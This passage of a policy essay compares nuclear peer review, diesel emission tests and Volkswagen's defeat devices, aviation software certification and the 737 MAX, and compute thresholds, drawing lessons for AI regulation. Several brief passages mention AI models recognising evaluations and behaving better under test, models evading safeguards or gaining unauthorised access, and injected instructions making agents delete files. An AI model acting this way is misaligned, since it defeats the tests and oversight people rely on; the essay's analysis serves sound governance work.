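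INPO probably helped, but the evidence does not show how much it would have achieved without the NRC. This now matters in practice, since Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture robust. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. If some of them start running reactors without joining INPO, researchers will finally be able to compare members with non-members, although differences in reactor design will complicate the comparison.

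### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head that covers the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water.

The NRC's performance indicators had not revealed the problem. One of them tracked how fast coolant leaked from the reactor system, but this leak was too slow to breach the limit. The danger came from the acid corroding the steel, which the indicator did not measure. Generating power while the damage grew also helped the plant's capacity factor, which would have fallen if the plant had shut down to examine the head.

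According to StoneTurn, the NRC, the General Accounting Office and the operator all concluded in their reviews that the plant and the NRC could have prevented the damage by following established procedures. A check on whether staff were cleaning and inspecting the head properly could have found the problem while the indicators still looked good. INPO's evaluations covered this kind of conduct but did not prevent the damage. The case is strong evidence against relying on results alone, and it shows that peer review can also miss a serious fault.

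Some indicators do reveal problems. StoneTurn notes that an index of the performance of backup safety systems identified 10 of the 16 problems that the NRC ranked above its lowest level of concern in 2007. The index measured the condition of equipment needed in an accident, which is much closer to the outcome than the number of hours a plant has run.

INPO responded to corrosion from leaking coolant at several plants by starting a programme of specialist visits in 2003. At a Senate hearing the next year, Senator George Voinovich asked NRC chairman Nils Diaz why the agency did not regulate safety culture. Diaz answered that this would draw the NRC into managing the plants, and pointed to INPO's work on it. INPO thus took on a kind of input-based standard that the NRC was reluctant to impose.

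### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it relies on staff to speak frankly. An operator may be less willing to admit that colleagues skip a check if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer could read it. INPO fought the campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years over access to its assessments and won in 1993. Rees obtained INPO documents only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that runs nuclear plants, is subject to freedom of information law.

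The NRC can read INPO's assessments at the plants. INPO also promises that if it learns a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, it will make sure the NRC finds out. People who live near a plant cannot read the assessments, so they cannot tell whether their utility is rated 1 or 4. Researchers also cannot check INPO's statement that the number of plants in the lower categories has "substantially declined".

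In 1985 industry leaders proposed a compromise in the Sillin Report, which the utilities had commissioned. The report recommended that INPO publish how many plants met its standard and name both the excellent plants and those needing special attention. StoneTurn says this was the only recommendation in the report that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, went further and called for publicly naming chronic poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance.

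The argument about candour applies most strongly to interview notes and staff comments. It is weaker for the overall scores, and weaker still for a yearly count of plants at each score, which would not expose any individual and would let outsiders see whether the industry was improving. Publishing the scores might still make evaluators more reluctant to give low ones. INPO's pressure on members works without publicity because the chief executives learn the scores, but outsiders have to trust INPO's own account of its effect.

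### Which of these conditions AI developers share

Frontier AI developers share a fate to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them. But no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents, and they compete for the same customers, so a rival's smaller failure could bring them business. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could let a neighbour's engineers into the control room without losing sales. An AI developer that admitted a competitor's staff would reveal its trade secrets to them.

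Frontier AI developers are few, which makes their situation closer to that of INPO's members. Their chief executives could meet in one room, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have already founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. The difficulty is keeping every developer in the system. Aalo Atomics, one of the new reactor companies, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework, and a new AI developer could say the same about a similar framework for AI.

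No federal agency in the United States licenses frontier AI models or can close a developer as the NRC can close a nuclear plant. Suspension from an AI industry body would therefore put much less pressure on a developer than INPO's criticism put on the operator of Peach Bottom.

AI developers also lack agreed measures. Engineers at any two nuclear plants can count scrams in the same way, and they have decades of records to compare. AI developers often run different tests under different conditions, and they replace their models so quickly that a trend may combine results from systems that aren't comparable. They could begin by agreeing how to count and report incidents, such as a model evading its safeguards or gaining access to a system without permission.

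Even with common measures, AI developers would have a weaker financial reason to act on them. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering a plant from a simple scram costs roughly $10 million, so preventing one also saves the utility money. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability before release may have to delay the product, and most of the people the delay protects will never be its customers.

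## Diesel engines and the laboratory emissions test

Limits on vehicle exhaust are output-based, unlike INPO's evaluations, in which evaluators mostly watch how people work. A carmaker can meet an exhaust limit by changing the fuel mixture, making the car lighter or fitting a device that cleans the exhaust, as Coglianese points out in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review).

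Enforcing a limit requires a test. The US Clean Air Act limits nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and to fine particles that damage health. A federal court described the certification procedure for truck engines in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc* (2002). A manufacturer needs a certificate for each engine family and model year. To get one, it must submit data showing that a representative engine met the limit on the Federal Test Procedure, a fixed sequence of speeds and loads run in a laboratory.

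The test result is the weight of NOx emitted divided by the work the engine did. An engine that emits 80 grams while doing 20 horsepower-hours of work has a result of 4.0 grams per horsepower-hour, which was the limit in 1998. Cars follow a similar fixed cycle on rollers, and their results are in grams per mile or kilometre.

The score comes from running one engine through a short test cycle in a laboratory, but it serves as a proxy for the emissions of thousands of engines over years of driving on the road.

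### Truck engines that ran cleaner in the laboratory

In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused seven manufacturers of selling truck engines that passed the test but emitted two to three times the NOx limit on the highway. It said the practice began in 1987. The difference came from the timing of fuel injection. Injecting fuel earlier in the engine's cycle saves fuel but produces more NOx, and an on-board computer can change the timing while the truck is moving.

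The federal test simulated city driving. Under those conditions the computers used the timing that limited NOx, and on long stretches of highway they switched to the timing that saved fuel. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), which the engine maker Caterpillar partly funded, reports that EPA put the fuel saving at 4% to 8%.

The companies denied breaking the law but settled in October 1998. According to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*, they paid $83.4 million, then the largest civil penalty in US environmental law, and agreed to spend more than $1 billion in all. The case covered 1.3 million engines. The companies said they could not remove the devices at once and still have engines anyone would buy, so they were allowed to keep selling their existing highway engines until October 2002. In return, they had to meet a new limit of 2.5 grams fifteen months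 earlier than the law required.

In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate that the excess NOx equalled the emissions of 65 million additional cars. They say the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

The manufacturers argued that the numerical limit applied only under the conditions of the test, and that the rules did not clearly forbid what they had done. They also said EPA had known about it for years. Morriss and colleagues largely agree. According to a congressional staff report they cite, Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data in June 1991 on a competitor's engine whose timing changed once it had run for longer than the test lasted. EPA officials said they discovered the problem only in 1997. The documents make it hard to believe that nobody there knew earlier, but some of the agency's engineers may have known without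 its enforcement lawyers hearing of it.

### Three diesel cars on American roads

The 1998 settlements bound only the companies that signed them, and carmakers continued to certify their diesels on rollers. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

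Complying without cheating would have cost money and taken up space in the car. One way to remove NOx is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which sprays a urea solution into the exhaust so that a catalyst can convert the NOx into less harmful gases. This requires a urea tank, and fitting one in a small model can mean redesigning the floor and repeating the crash tests. According to a trade publication quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, Volkswagen gave the larger Passat a urea system in 2012 but programmed it to use the fluid sparingly outside the test.

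The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars to find out whether diesels could be clean in real driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014) reports the results. The researchers first checked the cars for faults and found none. They then fitted portable instruments and drove five routes in California that covered highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one of the cars, car B, nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator ran cars A and B through the official test cycle in its laboratory.

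| Car | NOx control | On the five routes | On the laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx and later breaks it down | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | SCR with urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit |
| C | SCR with urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

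Ordinary explanations could not account for differences this large. A cold engine usually emits more NOx, but the cars were already warm when the road tests began. Car A also emitted more while burning soot out of its particle filter, but only by at most about 90%. Car B averaged six times the limit on the long drive, yet stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

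Their report is dated May 2014. WVU Today, the university's news service, identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. ICCT alerted Volkswagen and gave the results to EPA and the California regulator, which both began to investigate. The agencies eventually demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, it disclosed a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests. EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. The case covered about half a million cars in the United States, and *The Volkswagen 'Dieselgate' Clean Air Act Settlement* (2020) values the three federal consent decrees that followed at more than $20 billion.

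After the accusations against Volkswagen, the US government alleged in 2020 that Daimler had also sold more than 250,000 diesel vans and cars with undisclosed controls and defeat devices, according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

### Designing to a test and detecting it

A manufacturer that knows the test in advance will design for it. Caterpillar told EPA in 1978 that "manufacturers have no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed", and EPA accepted the point a year later. Engines built for the American test cycle did poorly on European tests, and vice versa, although nobody had programmed them to cheat.

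Designing to a test can still do serious harm. US regulators first tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers built airbags that protected people of that size but killed some children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a firm meeting a standard in the way that suits it best. The remedy for the airbags was a better test, with dummies of several sizes.

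A manufacturer can also write software that infers from the pattern of driving, or from some other sign, that a test is under way and makes the engine run differently. The test result is then almost useless for predicting the car's emissions on the road, even in driving conditions that closely resemble the test. This problem also arises with AI models that recognise evaluations.

US law tries to separate the two by banning defeat devices. Manufacturers must disclose any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. Such a part is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in driving that the manufacturer could reasonably expect, as Volkswagen's software plainly did. An engine that happens to run dirtier on the highway has no such device.

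The truck engines were harder to classify. Their timing changed after steady driving, which is normal for an engine but also a sign that it is not on the federal test. EPA had struggled with similar cases in cars since 1972, when its staff suggested asking whether a control was meant to detect the test cycle or to adapt to the engine's condition. It is hard to tell from software what its designers intended, and some controls legitimately allow higher emissions to protect an engine from damage.

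The ban on defeat devices is an input-based rule, which inspectors enforce by examining the engine's design. The emission limit depends on this ban to keep test results meaningful.

### Why rewarding the test score can raise pollution

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model also explains why firms would do both. In the model, piece rates can lead a machinist to shift effort from quality to quantity. The case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it for time and attention become harder to measure.

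Suppose a team of engineers is improving a truck that emits 8 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour in both city and highway driving. Each week the engineers spend on one kind of driving cuts emissions in that kind of driving by 0.4 grams per horsepower-hour. The truck does a fifth of its work in the city and the rest on the highway, and the official test covers only city driving.

| | Weeks on city driving | Weeks on highway driving | Test score | Average on the road |
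|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Bonus for a lower test score | 12 | 0 | 3.2 | 7.04 |

On a fixed salary, the engineers work ten weeks and divide their time as their employer asks. With a bonus, they work twelve weeks but spend all twelve on city driving. The bonus looks successful on the test, where the score falls from 6.0 to 3.2, but the truck's average emissions rise by 17%, to 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.04.

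Real engine makers had another reason to neglect highway emissions: their customers paid for fuel economy. When EPA later calculated the cost of bringing these engines from about 6 grams down to the new limit of 2.5, it included $3,620 in extra fuel over an average engine's life. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also allows for effort that changes the measure without producing anything of value, such as manipulating a firm's accounts. Test-detecting software is another example. Once written, it costs little to copy, and it lets the firm earn the whole reward without giving up any performance on the road.

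*The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash's longer study of the truck engines, similarly concludes from the history that the freedom that makes output-based standards attractive also lets firms find new ways to pass the test. A regulator cannot simply stop rewarding the score, as the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model might, because without a limit firms would have little reason to control NOx at all. The model's other two remedies are to measure more of what matters and to restrict the activities that compete with it.

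### Better tests and the remaining gap

The 1998 settlements both banned the disputed timing strategies after a transition period and added several tests to the original one. A European test measured emissions at 13 steady combinations of speed and load, which represented highway driving better than the original test did. A "not-to-exceed" limit capped emissions at about 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of conditions, so an engine with high highway emissions could no longer pass on a good average. The manufacturers also had to test engines already in use, and a limit on smoke stopped them from cutting NOx by producing more soot.

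These tests made the standard both harder to evade and harder to meet. An engineer at General Motors complained that an engine now had to meet the same emissions limit when hauling a full load uphill on a hot day as when running empty downhill on a cool one. Morriss and colleagues argue that EPA should have made the change through ordinary rulemaking, which would have required it to defend the costs in public and admit that its old test was inadequate.

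Within days of the Volkswagen notice, EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. ICCT reports that the European Union, the United States, China, India and South Korea now test emissions in real driving. The EU also requires member states to run a minimum number of independent tests each year.

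Road tests are harder for software to recognise, since traffic, weather and hills vary from one trip to the next. They still have to cover enough kinds of driving, because an inspector who had tested car B only on a flat highway at a steady speed would have passed it. The same university centre had developed an on-board system for trucks in the late 1990s, so portable instruments were available well before 2009. But regulators lacked a routine road-testing programme that would have caught Volkswagen's cars early.

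The evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. ICCT says that diesels certified to the strictest standards still sometimes emit two to four times the limit on the road. That is well below the 5 to 35 times measured on the two Volkswagens, but the figures come from different cars and methods, so they do not give a reliable rate of improvement. Better tests also did nothing to clean up older cars, which stay in use long after the rules change. ICCT estimated in 2025 that 16 million diesels with suspiciously high emissions were still on Europe's roads.

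### What the limits achieved

Both scandals were failures of measurement, but manufacturers did reduce emissions substantially. The NOx limit for new truck engines was 4.0 grams in 1998 and will be 0.035 grams from model year 2027, less than a hundredth as much. Similar limits apply to large off-road diesel machines, such as tractors and excavators. Their emissions have fallen by more than 77% since 2000 while their fuel use has grown by over 30%, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026). Emissions per gallon therefore fell by more than four-fifths. The Environmental Defense Fund campaigns for strict limits, but the reduction would still be large even if its figures were considerably wrong.

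The limits also let manufacturers choose a technology that the regulator had misjudged. When EPA wrote its 2001 truck standard, it expected companies to use NOx traps and discouraged SCR, partly because drivers might not refill the urea tank. Most manufacturers chose SCR anyway. A prescriptive standard written in 2001 would probably have required NOx traps.

To meet the 2002 deadline, Cummins and several others recirculated exhaust gas through the engine, while Caterpillar developed a different combustion system that it could also use in its off-road machines. Caterpillar missed the deadline and paid more than $54 million in penalties on engines that exceeded the limit. Cummins had invested in meeting the limit and opposed its rivals' request for a delay, arguing that a delay would put it at a severe disadvantage. When the penalty is large enough, a firm that complies early has a commercial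 reason to want the rule enforced.

Car C is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It used the same general technology as car B and met the limit on most of its routes, so the limit was achievable in much ordinary driving.

Firms would still have been tempted to evade input-based rules. Members of Responsible Care could satisfy a code about procedures without cutting their toxic emissions, and Coglianese accepts that firms can game any kind of rule. The advantage of the diesel limits was that an outsider could expose the evasion. Thompson and colleagues needed three cars, portable instruments and a numerical limit to compare the readings with. A rule requiring Volkswagen to have a sound emissions-management plan would not have given them that limit.

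### Loosening a standard without changing the limit

In July 2026 EPA proposed to relax its rules for 2027 trucks while keeping the 0.035-gram limit and its tests. Truck News' *EPA proposes tweaks to NOx rule, end of DEF deratements* lists the changes. Manufacturers would give a shorter emissions warranty than the 2023 rule requires, and the period over which an engine must keep meeting the standard would not lengthen until 2030. A manufacturer could build up to 5% of its output to the older limits until 2029 without using emission credits, and could pay a penalty to sell engines that miss the new limit.

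The most disputed change concerns urea, which truckers call diesel exhaust fluid. Under existing rules, a truck that runs out of it gives a series of warnings and then loses speed or power until the driver refills the tank. Under the proposal, new trucks would give only the warnings. The required loss of speed or power is a prescriptive rule that protects an output-based limit, because the certified engine stays clean only if someone keeps buying the fluid. EPA doubted SCR in 2001 because drivers might not refill the tank, and the proposal would remove this safeguard against that problem.

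EPA says the amended rule would keep about 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 version (FreightWaves, *Proposed EPA change keeps NoX limits in place, impacts other truck regulations*). It also estimates savings of up to $6,000 per engine. The savings are plausible, since an industry executive told Truck News that roughly half the expected price increase came from warranty and durability requirements (*Low-NOx rules still coming in 2027, but key details remain in flux*). But an association of owner-operators wanted to keep the longer warranty, which would have lasted 450,000 miles instead of 100,000 (Lockridge, 2026, *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*).

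The Environmental Defense Fund and its allies calculate that if 2% of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, heavy trucks' total NOx emissions from 2027 to 2055 would be 21% to 38% higher. If 20% did, emissions could more than quadruple. These are scenarios, not forecasts, because nobody knows how many drivers would ignore a dashboard light. But the groups say EPA did not estimate the effect of this change, and if they are right, EPA's 90% figure omits what could be the largest source of extra pollution.

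Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026). The new limit was due to take effect on 1 January.

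## Aircraft software and failure rates too low to test

Tests of three cars with portable instruments were enough to show that diesels were breaking their emission limit. Airliner systems also have an output-based target, but the failures it covers are so rare that no test could show whether a system meets it. US regulations require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, which usually means losing the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, interprets that phrase in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

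Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the number to accident records. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, they caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and the target for all systems together was set at less than one per ten million. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, so each was allowed a hundredth of that total, or less than one per billion flight hours.

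The target sounds extreme only when one considers a single aircraft rather than a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 possible kinds of failure occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the same fleet would have about ten accidents in that time.

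### Why testing cannot confirm the target

If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(-rT). To be 95% confident that r is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs a test long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would survive it no more than 5% of the time. This means exp(-rT) must be at most 0.05, so rT must be at least 3.0 and T about 3 × 10⁹ hours. On one machine, the test would take about 340,000 years. A thousand machines running day and night would need over 340 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

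Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten.

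Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an engineer should believe after a test. If she begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, she needs a billion hours of testing or very good other reasons to trust the software.

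Finding and fixing faults during the test helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, running the test almost twelve times as long raised the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold.

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it, and they have tried something similar with software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the aircraft uses whatever answer at least two of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than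 independence would predict. Showing that three versions on an aircraft fail independently would take about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

Engineers can test a system faster than it runs in real use if it receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 days. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. But the results depend on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

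### Three million tasks for an AI agent

The same reasoning applies to separate trials. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 - p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer would need about three million tasks with no wrongful deletion to show, with 95% confidence, that an AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's files in fewer than one task in a million.

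Three million tasks would cost $300,000 at ten cents each, which is affordable, unlike 340,000 years of flying. The difficulty is ensuring that the tasks are clean, representative and independent.

A run is clean only if no wrongful deletion happened, including any that nobody noticed. People cannot read three million records, so the developer has to use software to check most of them. If the checker misses half the wrongful deletions, the developer needs six million tasks, and it can make this correction only if it knows what share the checker misses. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, it also has to restart the count, because the new version may have new faults.

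Representative tasks are like those that customers will give the agent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability estimate holds only for the conditions of the test, and that nobody knows how to convert it to other conditions. Customers will set tasks that the developer did not think of, and some people will try to trick the agent. A model that detects a test may also behave better during the test than afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars did.

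Tasks are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A developer might write 3,000 tasks and produce 1,000 variants of each by changing names and dates. If the agent treats all the variants of a task alike, the developer has run only 3,000 independent trials, which support a claim of one failure in a thousand. Failures in use may not be independent either, because every copy of the agent has the same weaknesses. If an attacker finds an instruction that makes one copy delete files, the same instruction will probably work on the others.

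Even a perfect test result would support only a modest claim, because an agent that handles ten million tasks a day would still make ten wrongful deletions a day at a rate of one per million tasks.

### How DO-178C replaces the missing test

Butler and Finelli say that anyone who wants to put software in charge of an aircraft is in a "terrible bind". The regulator must either accept a much higher failure rate or give up on proving the rate by experiment. Aviation regulators kept the target but stopped asking for experimental proof that software meets it. According to FAA guidance, exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all the states they might be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned, systematic effort to find and correct errors while they design and build the system.

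The main standard for software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American aviation standards body, wrote with its European counterpart. The first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011, which regulators recognised in 2013 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). The standard sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. In the table below, the permitted probabilities come from the FAA and the counts of objectives from Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing such software.

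| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
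| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

A simplified example is software that moves the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch an aircraft's nose up or down. The manufacturer first asks what would happen if the software pushed the nose down just after take-off. The aircraft would probably hit the ground, so the failure is catastrophic.

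Engineers can then estimate a failure rate for the hardware. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation does not work for software, because software does not wear out and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The elevator software is therefore assigned to level A, and its developers must meet 71 objectives instead of demonstrating a failure rate.

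The developers write requirements, such as a maximum speed at which the elevators may move. They break these into more detailed requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. Testers then write tests for each requirement and measure how much of the code the tests run.

How thorough the tests must be depends on the software's level. Suppose an instruction moves the elevators if hydraulic pressure is normal and either the pilot or the autopilot commands it. At level C the tests must run every instruction, so one test in which the elevators move is enough. At level B the testers also need a case in which the elevators do not move. At level A they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes at least four tests.

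None of these steps measures how often the software will fail, so DO-178C is an input-based standard. It falls between the prescriptive and management-based kinds. It names activities and the qualities that documents and tests must have, but Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that developers may use other methods if the certifiers agree.

When a target can't be tested, some regulators in other industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for its use. British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s didn't let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, which encouraged plants to have separate backup systems.

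### No experiment behind the standard

If nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, no experiment can show that following DO-178C produces it. The table above puts level A beside 10⁻⁹ only because both apply to catastrophic failures. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier edition for requiring a very low failure probability but accepting evidence that could not establish it. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, found little compelling evidence that such standards work. They compare relying on these standards to an experiment in which developers build the software and learn only later whether it was safe.

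A record of successful projects does not help much, because there are too few projects. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if someone starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next one is still one in twelve.

Aviation software has an excellent safety record, which defenders of the standards cite in reply. Graydon and Holloway give several reasons why this record doesn't prove that the standards are responsible. Careful developers might have produced safe software without the standards, and some assessors may have been more lenient than others. A process that worked for older systems may also work less well for more complex ones.

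The record is also too short to confirm the target for any one system. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If a program on those aircraft never caused a catastrophic failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target. This bound also assumes that nobody changed the program during those 30 years.

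Service history is good evidence that the whole system of aviation safety works, including backup equipment, trained pilots and accident investigation, but it's weaker evidence for the 71 objectives. Meeting the objectives probably does catch errors, since reviewing requirements and testing code find real mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating such work as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. They also complain that the industry has collected little data on how well each practice works, which it could have done without an impractically long test.

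### How the process failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because an incorrect sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

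The software responded to a high reading as its requirements specified, so checking the code more thoroughly against those requirements would not have revealed the danger. Holloway and Graydon had observed before the crashes that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. On the 737 MAX, the safety process and the system requirements both failed to prevent the danger.

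Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. The permitted probability was therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. This allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the classification.

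The classification depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots did not face the several alarms that the failure would also set off. Many airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

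FAA staff did not check all of this themselves. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm, on its behalf, that a design meets the rules. This is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few specialists to check everything. But those employees also depend on the company for pay and promotion. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing could therefore follow the required process on paper even though its analysis was wrong.

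After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction and reminded pilots how to respond, again relying on them to react correctly. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and pilots had to train for the fault in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which of a manufacturer's employees could act for it. The law also required the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating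 checks on critical features.

The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out another part of the law, which called for clearer records of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. If a safety analysis relies on the crew to correct a fault, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex situations it may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. But the FAA says that estimating the probability of crew errors is not yet feasible. If pilots can recognise the warning and their workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that they will correct the fault. A calculated failure rate of one in a billion can therefore depend on a crew response whose failure rate has not been estimated.

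## Training compute as the trigger for AI rules

Boeing itself judged how serious an MCAS fault would be, and that judgement determined how strictly the rules treated the software. To decide which AI developers to regulate, lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rather than relying on companies' own judgements like this. Once that number passes a fixed threshold, the model's developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks.

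The compute threshold determines only which developers the rules cover. Exceeding it breaks no rule, and staying below it doesn't show that a model is safe. OSHA's accident rule similarly uses the quantity of chemicals to determine which firms it covers. But a tonne of a given chemical remains equally dangerous from year to year, while developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

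Lawmakers knew that training compute was a proxy for a model's capabilities. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), part of the Act's official reasoning, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

### A number the developer knows in advance

A developer can work out the compute before training starts. For most language models, engineers estimate it from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data:

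training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

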